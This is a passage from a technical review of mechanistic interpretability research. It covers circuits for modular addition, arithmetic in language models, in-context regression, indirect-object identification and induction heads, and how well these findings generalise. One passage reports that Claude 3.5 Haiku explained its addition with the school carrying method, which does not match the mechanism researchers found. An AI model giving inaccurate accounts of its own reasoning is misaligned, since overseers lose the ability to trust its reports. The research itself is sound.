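The table compares how much researchers have explained about the four kinds of agent studied in most detail. I calculated the CoinRun network's size from its list of layers, assuming that its convolutions preserve the size of the grid.

| Agent | Parameters | What researchers found | Most direct test | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | About 360,000 | Object detectors | Removing one causes collisions | How objects determine a jump |
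| Maze agent | 3.5 million | Channels that track the cheese | Changing one activation redirects the agent | How it finds a route |
| VPT | 250 million | Heads that use recent and key frames | Wiping the memory stops it from crafting | What it takes from each frame |
| OpenVLA and π0 | 7 billion and 3 billion | Vectors linked to speed and height | Activating them changes movements | How an image leads to a grasp |

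None of these explanations is as complete as the account of path channels in Sokoban, which describes how routes begin, grow and compete. In CoinRun and the maze, researchers found some of the task variables, *z*, inside a network that had to extract them from pixels. They explained little about how the encoder computes those variables or how the later layers turn them into actions. The second gap is more surprising, because a network given *z* directly would also have to turn it into actions.

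Pixels may still make the later layers harder to explain. A buzzsaw covers many pixels and offers several cues, such as its colour and outline, so a network can learn several detectors for it, whereas a one-hot code offers only one cue. This could be why removing the buzzsaw detector left the agent partly able to avoid buzzsaws, and why the maze agent tracked cheese in 11 channels. But networks can also duplicate information for other reasons, and the maze agent might have used just as many channels if it had seen the maze as a code instead of pixels.

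Size is a weaker explanation for why the smaller agents are hard to interpret. The CoinRun network is about 700 times smaller than VPT, and its designers used few layers to make it easier to interpret, but they still could not work out how its later layers combined objects. Size matters more for VPT and the robot models, mainly because experiments are slow and there are many components to test.

Differences in research effort and aims probably account for much of the rest. Several groups have studied closely related Sokoban networks, and one traced its network's plans down to individual weights. Mini and colleagues were looking for goals rather than a route-finding algorithm. Jucys and colleagues removed single attention outputs and recommended studying the connections between heads next. The tasks also differ, since a Sokoban plan is a set of routes that researchers can draw on the board,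 whereas a good Minecraft policy may have no short description in any input format.

The maze agent offers the best chance to separate these causes. Its network is fairly small, its task has well-known solutions, and researchers could replace its image with a 25 × 25 grid of codes without changing the maze. If its route-finding were just as hard to explain when it received codes instead of pixels, pixels would not be the main obstacle.

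## Do algorithms found in small arithmetic and regression models appear in language models?

Researchers have recovered complete algorithms from small networks trained on arithmetic. Those networks receive one token per number, so their inputs are already the task's variables. Language models also add numbers, but they learn to do so from ordinary text. If they use the same algorithms, the findings from handcrafted inputs transfer to them. Linear regression allows a similar comparison, because small transformers can learn to fit a line to examples in their input, and language models also learn from examples in a prompt.

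### Adding on a circle

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where three hours after ten is one o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Its input is two numbers and an equals sign. Each number is a one-hot code with 113 entries, which identifies the number but doesn't encode that 6 comes after 5.

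The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised them, but it needed around 10,000 passes through the training data to answer the other pairs correctly. This delayed success is called grokking.

The trained network places each number on a circle. It stores the number *a* as cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, and combines two numbers using the identities

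cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

On a clock, *w* is 30 degrees. Ten is at 300 degrees, with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.87, and three is at 90 degrees, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, the position of one o'clock.

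The network then gives each candidate answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). On a single circle, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87. Adding a second circle, on which each hour advances 150 degrees, widens this small gap. The right answer then totals 2, its neighbours total 0, and no wrong answer totals more than 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed uses five such circles.

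The evidence for this account is unusually complete. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms explains 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing the scores with this sum cut the error on unseen pairs to about a fifth. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

The input format made the circles easier to find, but the network had to learn them because they were not in the input. With one token per number, researchers can list the 113 internal codes in numerical order and look for waves along the list. They can also test every possible problem. Sokoban researchers get similar help from the input format because they can lay activations over the board.

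*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) tried images instead. Its network, a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise, also represents numbers with periodic features and combines them using trigonometric identities, so the algorithm doesn't depend on one-hot codes. In the case it analyses, however, each number always has the same picture, which identifies the number as reliably as a code does, as a Sokoban sprite identifies an object. Recognising varied handwriting would be a harder test.

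### The same tokens, a different algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some used the method above, which the paper calls the Clock. Others used the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. Small changes to the network produced a different method from the same kind of input.

On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4. The midpoint between 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8, and that pair also adds up to 4 on a clock. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line it is on. The scores are

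Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor shrinks to zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. A Pizza network compensates by using several circles. A network that Zhong and colleagues studied got 32.8 percent of problems right with only one of its circles and 91.4 percent with three. For each of the three circles alone, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75 percent.

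The networks tended to use the Clock when their attention could vary with the input, and the Pizza when the researchers held attention nearly constant. Wider networks also tended to use the Pizza. Many networks used neither method. By a strict test, only 34 percent of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, compared with 6 to 12 percent of networks with two to four layers.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different circuits share one algorithm at a more abstract level. Even if they do, networks given one token per number still learned different concrete algorithms. An explanation of one small network may therefore fail even for another small network with identical inputs.

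### Periodic features in language models

Many language models also receive small numbers as single tokens. GPT-2-XL has a token for every number up to 520, and Llama 3 has one for every number up to 999. In a prompt such as "15 + 93", each number therefore has the same format as in the small networks. The training differs, because a language model's training data also uses these tokens for prices, dates and page numbers.

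Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on addition problems worded in five ways, with numbers up to 260. It then solved 99.7 percent of unseen problems. Its layers raised the scores of possible answers in wave-like patterns, called Fourier features. Slow waves raised the scores of numbers of roughly the right size, while fast waves, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, did so for numbers that had the right last digit or were correctly odd or even.

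To test whether the model needs both kinds of wave, Zhou and colleagues removed each kind from its attention layers or from its MLP layers, which process each token position separately. The table shows the percentage of problems the model still solved.

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1 | 35.9 |
| Fast | 78.4 | 98.1 |

The errors also fitted the explanation. Removing slow waves from the MLP layers often produced answers that were wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but had the correct last digit. Removing fast waves from the attention layers produced answers that were wrong by less than 6.

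The Fourier features depended on training with ordinary text. Zhou and colleagues trained a GPT-2-XL network on addition alone, with the same tokens, and it solved 94.4 percent of problems without developing these features. A smaller GPT-2 trained the same way solved 54 percent. It solved every test problem when they gave it fixed number embeddings, the vectors that represent number tokens, from a model trained on text. Training on text had turned arbitrary tokens into more useful inputs, which is close to what people do when they handcraft an observation.

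Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, went further and proposed that language models use the Clock. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, without extra training, add two numbers from 0 to 99. All three models represent a number as a helix, which combines circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 with a straight line that tracks the number's size. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two helices to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

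Causal interventions support the claim that GPT-J represents numbers as a helix. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's activations for a number with a fitted helix, the replacement restored most of the effect of the true activations, and much more than a polynomial of similar complexity did. But they could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one. They suggest that GPT-J uses the trigonometric identities, which would mean it implements the Clock algorithm, but other calculations could give the same result.

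Attention and MLP layers also do different things in different models. In GPT-2-XL, attention layers contributed much to the exact last digit. In GPT-J, they mostly moved the numbers to where the MLP layers added them.

### One algorithm or many rules?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a different conclusion about two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and two versions of Llama 3. They first identified the components that matter for arithmetic, then examined the 200 most important neurons (single units of an MLP layer) in each middle and late layer. Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. For example, one is most active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. For 226 − 68, it and several other neurons together raise the score of 158.

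Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91 percent of these neurons in Llama3-8B to at least one type of rule. Switching off all the neurons assigned to a rule lowered accuracy on problems where the rule should apply by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and usually lowered it less on other problems. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and regard Fourier features as only part of it. They also acknowledge that people chose the types of rule, so neurons may fit these categories even if the categories don't reflect how the model computes.

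The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even sums follows a simple rule, but its activation is also a wave with a period of 2. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 helps establish the rough size of the sum, as a wave with a long period does. The accounts disagree about whether the neurons work together to compute one value, the sum, or each add separate evidence for an answer. The helix for the sum supports the first view. The many neurons that fit no wave, and the mistakes these models make on easy problems, support the second. GPT-J, for example, got only 80.5 percent of Kantamneni and Tegmark's two-digit sums right.

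Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), describes a similar mixture. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the rough size of the answer. Another contains something like an entry in an addition table, which responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and favours answers ending in 5. Together, the two paths produce 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the one, which does not match the mechanism found in the study.

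Lindsey and colleagues traced these paths in a more readable copy of parts of the model, then tested their hypotheses by intervening on the original. They found satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, not as a complete account. Still, the slow and fast waves in GPT-2-XL can also be described as a rough size combined with an exact last digit, although the two studies used very different models and methods.

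### Six months after August

Questions about months are closer to the small networks' task, because months wrap around after twelve. Llama-3.1-8B also represents the months in a circle, so one might assume that it finds the month six months after August by moving halfway round the circle.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 into February. At layer 18, where the addition happens, they could not find the circle of months at the position where the answer forms, but it appeared there several layers later.

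In the main test, Feucht and colleagues copied activations between prompts. When they copied the relevant part from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem, Llama tended to answer 14. Over all month questions, it gave the expected sum more than 60 percent of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and it never answered with a month. Copying from 6 + 8 into a question about months made it answer February. The test also showed that Llama made some mistakes because it added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. In 63 percent of interventions on questions it had answered wrongly, the copied activations still contained the right sum, such as 30 for "twenty months after October", which Llama often gets wrong.

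Most of layer 18's contribution to addition comes from 28 neurons, 0.2 percent of those in its MLP. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86 percent. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Each neuron follows a fairly simple pattern, and the outputs of each group add up to a point on a circle that represents the sum. So, at least in this layer, simple rules and a trigonometric representation describe the same neurons.

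Llama adds using circles, as the small networks do, but it uses them differently. A network trained to add modulo 113 wraps around during the addition, on circles suited to 113, whereas Llama adds on circles suited to the decimal system and wraps around afterwards. Feucht and colleagues studied only this model and did not explain how it converts a sum into a month.

### What happens when a number has several tokens?

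Fourier features are so common that finding them is weak evidence on its own. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined and in much older word-representation methods. The same waves appear even in a count of how often each number occurs in text, where no model is involved.

Fu and colleagues also tested whether a linear probe could recover a number's remainder from its code. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, probes for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer. They scored about 0 on an LSTM trained on the same text, although the LSTM's waves were stronger. Strong waves can be useless to a probe if the codes for numbers with the same last digit also vary a lot in other ways.

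How a model splits numbers into tokens can determine whether usable features form. Fu and colleagues trained transformers on addition alone, with one token for every number from 0 to 999. Longer numbers need several tokens, so 120,742 + 300,651 becomes

[120] [742] + [300] [651] = [421] [393]

The last pair adds up to 1,393, so the network must output 393 and carry 1. Each output token is

output = (first token + second token + carry) mod 1,000

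so splitting the numbers turns ordinary addition into several modular additions. Networks trained on numbers of up to nine digits developed clear circles, and probes recovered remainders for 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When every number and sum fitted in one token, nothing had to wrap around. The features then varied with the training method and the random starting point, and probes stayed near chance.

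This is direct evidence that the input format can affect what an interpretability researcher finds. Contrary to the usual expectation, the simpler format, with one token per number, gave the less consistent representation. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the single-token networks trained repeatedly on only about 500,000 different problems, while the others trained on a far greater variety. But changing the number base also changed the features, as expected. Training in base 15 produced features for 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, which does not break down into smaller independent remainders, probes stayed at chance.

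Most explanations of addition in language models cover only single-token numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose such numbers for simplicity. They point out that a model such as Gemma-2-9B, which has a separate token for each digit, must use further steps to combine the digits. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their own conclusions might change for such models, because the addition method taught in school works on separate digits.

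*Close enough?* (2026) describes two relevant findings. Baeumel and colleagues found that language models use separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when a three-digit number is one token. Wen and colleagues studied longer additions, such as ten-digit ones, where answers tend to be off by one because noise pushes an internal carry signal over a digit boundary. When a sum is a single token, no carry passes between output tokens, so studies limited to such sums could easily miss this kind of error.

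### A gradient step in one attention layer

Zhong and colleagues mention linear regression as another task on which small networks had seemed to rediscover a known algorithm. Each prompt contains pairs of inputs and answers that follow a hidden linear rule, then a new input whose answer the network must predict. The network's weights don't change, so it must infer the rule from the prompt, which is called in-context learning.

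In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed how one attention layer can do this. Gradient descent improves a rule by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its errors. For *N* examples and the rule *y* = *Wx*, one step is

new *W* = *W* − (η/*N*) Σ (*Wxᵢ* − *yᵢ*) *xᵢ*

where η sets the size of the step. Starting from *W* = 0, the prediction for a new input *x* after one step is

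prediction = (η/*N*) Σ *yᵢ* (*xᵢ* · *x*)

An attention layer compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from every other token, and uses the results to weight the "values" it collects. Without softmax, the function that normally rescales these weights, its output is

output = Σ *valueᵢ* (*keyᵢ* · *query*)

The two formulas match if the key is *xᵢ*, the query is *x* and the value is *yᵢ* times η/*N*. For example, suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and η is 0.2. The layer outputs 0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3, so one step gets halfway to the right answer, 6. A second layer can work on the remaining errors, 1 and 2, and add 0.1 × (1 × 1 × 3 + 2 × 2 × 3) = 1.5, for a total of 4.5.

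Von Oswald and colleagues also trained such layers on random regression problems. A single trained layer made almost the same predictions as one well-chosen gradient step. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and behaved like a variant that also transforms the inputs.

The construction depends on a handcrafted format in which each token holds both an input *xᵢ* and its answer *yᵢ*, whereas in ordinary text a question and its answer are never in the same token. The layer has to use *xᵢ* to calculate the weight on *yᵢ*. If *yᵢ* were in a separate token, that token's key would contain nothing about *xᵢ*, and the layer could not calculate the right weight.

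In *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers on sequences whose tokens did not already combine an input with its answer. Each item in a sequence was a list of numbers, produced from the previous item by a hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict the next item. Each item was therefore both the answer to the previous one and the input for the next. The first layers learned to copy each item into the following token, so that one token held both an input and its answer. Later layers then behaved much like steps of gradient descent on these pairs.

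The network could therefore join the tokens itself and did not need them joined in advance. But the items were still exact lists of numbers generated by a linear rule. The network had to pair the task's variables, but it did not first have to extract them from anything like text.

### Do language models learn from examples by gradient descent?

In *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) questioned whether these results apply to real language models. They pointed out that the small networks were trained specifically on in-context regression, whereas language models train on text and acquire in-context learning as a by-product. The weights in the theoretical constructions also have properties that real models' weights lack.

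They then compared the two kinds of learning in LLaMA-7B by putting examples in the prompt or training the model on the same examples with gradient descent. The two methods changed the model's outputs differently, to a degree that depended on the dataset and the number of examples. They also differed in their sensitivity to the order of the examples. A gradient step that uses all the examples at once gives the same result in any order, but reordering the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answers.

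One result partly answers the argument about order. In most language models, a token can receive information only from earlier tokens, so the processing of the first example can't depend on the last. *CausalLM Is Not Optimal for In-Context Learning* (Ding, Levinboim and colleagues, 2023) showed that attention restricted in this way corresponds to a form of gradient descent that processes examples one after another, where order matters. Some sensitivity to order is therefore compatible with gradient descent, although this doesn't show that language models use it.

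The comparison of outputs is also weaker evidence than it appears to be. Ordinary gradient descent changes the language model's own weights, whereas the construction updates a small linear rule that exists only in the activations. A model could update such a rule without behaving as if gradient descent had changed its weights. But this defence makes the hypothesis harder to test, because researchers would have to identify the internal rule and locate it. They have done this for addition, where they can find a sum of 14 at layer 18, copy it into another prompt and predict the answer. The studies of in-context gradient descent described here include no comparable intervention on a model trained on ordinary text.

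In regression, small transformers that received each input and its output as separate tokens first joined them into pairs, then used the pairs. Language models have at least one component that does something similar. Induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues linked to in-context learning in 2022, rely on an earlier head that attaches to each token information about the one before it. Evidence is missing for the next stage, in which the model would use the joined pairs in a gradient step.

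In most addition studies, researchers chose numbers that the tokeniser keeps as single tokens, so the network did not have to reconstruct them. Months are an exception, because the token for "August" doesn't indicate that it is the eighth month. Llama still treated it as 8 and passed it to the mechanism it uses for numerals. The model therefore extracted the variable that a handcrafted input would have supplied, and used it in a calculation that researchers can partly explain.

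## Do circuits found on template prompts hold for other prompts and larger models?

The addition studies gave language models problems in a fixed form, such as "15 + 93". Studies of ordinary language often get similar regularity from a template, a sentence with slots for a few words. The model learned from varied text, so the template can't have shaped its mechanisms the way a coded board might shape a Sokoban agent's. But researchers observe those mechanisms only on the template's sentences, and a circuit found there may explain only a small part of what the model does on other prompts.

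### Sentences with slots

The best-known example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this. This 2019 language model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They built their prompts from 15 templates, filling the slots with random single-token names, places and objects.

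Like a handcrafted observation for a game-playing network, the template fixes the variables, here the giver (John) and the receiver (Mary), and where each one appears. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) divides every prompt into nine labelled spans, such as "first mention of the giver", so that researchers can average activations over many prompts at the same span. This averaging fails if the two names swap places, so the paper treats prompts that mention Mary first and those that mention John first as separate datasets.

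The template also limits the possible answers. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small gives the receiver a higher probability than the giver in 99.3 percent of cases, but the receiver's average probability is only 49 percent, which leaves much of the probability on words other than the two names. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) allows only the two names as answers and counts 640 errors in 60,000 prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7 percent accuracy for the same model, perhaps because it scores the most likely token out of all tokens. It lists the single-token answer and the controlled variation of the templates among its reasons for choosing the task.

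### How GPT-2 small picks the name

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. The main classes carry out a short algorithm:

1. Find the names that have appeared so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears twice (John).
3. Output the remaining name (Mary).

"Duplicate token heads" are active at the second "John" and signal that this token has occurred before. "S-inhibition heads" move that signal to the last word of the prompt, where it makes "name mover heads" attend less to John. The name mover heads then attend mostly to Mary and copy her name to the output. The other classes include backup name movers, which take over only if researchers disable the main ones, and negative name movers, which lower the score of the right answer.

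To find these heads, the researchers measured

score difference = score of "Mary" − score of "John"

which averaged 3.56, equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on a prompt containing three unrelated names, and looked for heads whose replacement changed the difference most.

To test the circuit as a whole, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over prompts from the same template, again with three unrelated names. This average removes information about which name is which but keeps whatever is constant in the template, including the grammatical role of each position. Heads outside the circuit can therefore still signal that a name should come next, so the circuit explains how the model chooses Mary over John but not why it predicts a name at all. It also leaves the MLP layers unexplained, although the model needs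 them for the task, and it failed the researchers' most demanding tests of completeness.

### The same task in a larger model

A circuit finding may fail to hold when the model is larger or when the inputs are more varied, and each possibility needs its own test. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) first tested model size by studying Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, roughly 600 times as many as GPT-2 small.

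They studied how Chinchilla gets from the text of the right answer to its letter in multiple-choice questions. When it had to give the letter, a version with 7 billion parameters scored 26 percent, about the same as guessing, while the 70-billion version scored 68 percent. Every prompt ended with "Answer: (" so that the model would predict a single letter. They measured each component's effect on the right letter relative to the average for A, B, C and D. As in the IOI study, this measure leaves out how the model knows what kind of answer to give.

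The existing techniques worked despite the model's size. A set of 45 components, made up of 32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers, accounted for 80 percent of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter. Some of these heads attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues could compress the information that such a head uses into three dimensions without hurting its performance on normal questions, and these dimensions seemed to represent "the Nth item in a list". But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this description explained only part of the head's behaviour.

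In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked the circuits for IOI and three other simple tasks over 300 billion tokens of training. They used models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints. Name mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes. Later in training, different heads sometimes did the same job, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Larger models used more components to carry it out. For IOI, they used 70 prompts from Wang and colleagues' generator, so they varied the model and the amount of training but not the prompts.

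Even on the same prompts, models from different families can work differently. In GPT-2 small, heads that suppress repeated words lower the score of the right name, whereas in Pythia they mostly lower the score of the wrong one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) introduces a test for such differences that doesn't require describing the algorithms. The test creates variants of each model by altering components outside its known IOI circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. It then checks whether the model's internal representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. The test's score is close to 1 when this comparison doesn't distinguish the two models.

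Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models. By this measure, an explanation of IOI in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters also applies to one with 2.8 billion, but not to a GPT-2 model of similar size. Two of the Pythia models were somewhat closer to GPT-2 than the others were. The test relies on earlier studies to identify which components lie outside each circuit.

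Analysing large models is also getting faster. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) fit a sparse regression to recorded activations instead of intervening on the model. On a benchmark of 16 artificial cases and IOI, this method recovered circuits about as accurately as leading methods and took much less time. They also applied it to models with up to 9 billion parameters. The method still returns one circuit per task, which is correct only if the model handles all the prompts in the same way.

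### Other prompts for the same task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested that assumption. They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and four tasks:

- IOI
- entity binding, in which the prompt lists several objects and the box that holds each one, and the model names the object in a particular box
- addition
- sequence completion, in which a list of names repeats and the model supplies the next one

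They wrote 32 variants of these tasks by changing the number of items, the wording or the kind of label. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to search for a circuit and 200 others to test it. A circuit consisted of the 5 percent of connections between components that seemed to matter most.

To test a circuit, they ran the model with activations from an altered prompt in place of everything outside the circuit. They then calculated

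faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(empty))

where *m* is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one, and "empty" is the model with the circuit's components replaced as well. If *m* is 3 for the full model, −1 for the empty one and 2 for the circuit, then faithfulness is (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75. It can exceed 1 if the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

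The researchers then tested each circuit on the prompts of a related variant. A transfer failed if the circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than random variation between samples of test prompts could explain. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions and 86 in only one. For example, some entity-binding prompts listed eight objects and asked about one. On Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the eighth object's own circuit scored 0.93. That circuit also worked on questions about the first object.

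Seven pairs failed in both directions. The table gives the faithfulness of each circuit in percent.

| Task and model | Prompts A | Prompts B | On A: A's circuit | On A: B's circuit | On B: B's circuit | On B: A's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Names | Letters | 73 | 60 | 83 | 56 |
| IOI, Llama | Names | Letters | 90 | 79 | 92 | 78 |
| IOI, Qwen | Names | Letters | 93 | 66 | 84 | 76 |
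| IOI, Llama | Three people | Extra sentence | 98 | 73 | 98 | 91 |
| Entity binding, Qwen | Third object | Eighth object | 108 | 96 | 93 | 39 |
| Entity binding, Qwen | Fourth object | Eighth object | 98 | 92 | 93 | 63 |
| Entity binding, Llama | First object | Eighth object | 97 | 79 | 91 | 52 |

The seven failures are not all independent. Three of the four IOI failures come from the same change, replacing "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y", and all three entity-binding failures involve the last object in the list. One failure was also marginal, a drop of 5.9 points when random variation could explain a drop of 5.3.

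The change from names to letters is still informative because it failed in all three models, even though each answered at least 99.8 percent of the letter prompts correctly. The letter prompts were therefore not simply too hard. But the change also adds a pattern that prompts ending in "to" don't have. The letter prompts end in "gave a drink to Person", after three earlier uses of "Person", each followed by a letter. A model could partly rely on continuing that pattern.

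No addition or sequence completion pair failed in both directions. The evidence for addition is weak because the researchers tested just five pairs, all on Llama, the only one of the three models that met their accuracy requirement. In those tests, the circuit for "10 + 50 =" worked fully on sums written as questions in words. The result for sequence completion is clearer because all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions, compared with three of 21 for IOI.

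The variant with an extra sentence shows that a circuit and its verbal description can generalise differently. In one example, "Mary was talking on the phone" comes between the two halves of the usual prompt, so both names appear twice. The three-step algorithm would discard both names and have no answer. GPT-2 small still got 68.4 percent of these prompts right, compared with about 99 percent of ordinary ones. On the variant, the circuit found on ordinary prompts scored 0.61, slightly better than the 0.56 scored by the circuit found on the variant itself. The ordinary-prompt circuit came from Rai and colleagues' automatic search and differs from Wang and colleagues' 26 heads, but the connections that matter for ordinary prompts still seem to do something more flexible than discarding repeated names.

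### Does a different circuit mean a different mechanism?

Searching for a circuit on more varied prompts may not solve the problem of narrow templates, because the search can return one circuit that combines separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. On Llama, the addition circuit had a faithfulness score of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its connections, 28 percent were in both of the original circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit and 55 percent only in the entity-binding circuit. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains one mechanism. The effect did not appear in two of the nine mixtures they tested with a cruder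 search method.

They propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. The method estimates which connections matter for each prompt and puts prompts with similar patterns together. It doesn't use variant labels, although in these tests the researchers set the number of groups to the number of variants. For the seven pairs above, at least 87 percent of the prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50 percent for random groups. The circuits for these groups clearly separated the two variants in only four of the seven cases. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than dividing the prompts at random. The researchers therefore treat the groups as hypotheses, and someone still has to work out what the prompts in each group have in common. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces separate circuits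 for individual IOI prompts instead of groups.

Counting shared connections, another common way to compare circuits, can be misleading. Rai and colleagues measured overlap as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. When they split one variant's prompts in half, the circuits from the two halves had an overlap of only 0.58. The overlap for the seven failed pairs ranged from 0.30 to 0.48, compared with 0.026 for random circuits. They also cite *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) as showing that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task. Two searches may therefore return different circuits even if the model is doing the same thing.

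This helps explain two results on subject-verb agreement, in which a model must follow "the keys to the cabinet" with "are". *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compared circuits for different sentence templates in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. The paper concludes that the model uses different circuits for different templates. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) instead tested whether one agreement circuit was sufficient for other sentences, and found that it worked on other templates, more natural sentences, and subjects or verbs that the researchers had left out of the search.

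That paper also tested six small variations of its main template, such as one with an added adjective. The circuit scored between 81 and 88 percent on five of them, compared with 83 percent on the original. It failed only when an adverb came before the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet usually". The paper suggests that this is because the last part of the circuit works only directly after a noun phrase. Testing only the original template would not have revealed this restriction.

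### Why induction heads generalise

Induction heads are the best evidence that circuits can hold for inputs other than those on which researchers found them. They continue patterns from earlier in a text. If "Ada" came before "Lovelace", an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada". It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which attaches a record of "Ada" to "Lovelace". At the second "Ada", the induction head attends to the token with that record and copies "Lovelace".

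Researchers at Anthropic first described induction heads in transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then studied 34 transformers of various sizes during training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed early in training, at the same time as the models suddenly got better at using earlier text. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* also describes them as emerging when large transformers train on natural language.

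Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads using a repeated sequence of random tokens. This input is artificial, but it has no grammar or slots for particular kinds of word, so a head that passes the test follows a rule that works for any tokens. They also claimed, more broadly, that induction heads account for most of large models' ability to learn from their prompts. They consider the evidence for this claim strong in small models without MLP layers, but mainly correlational in large ones.

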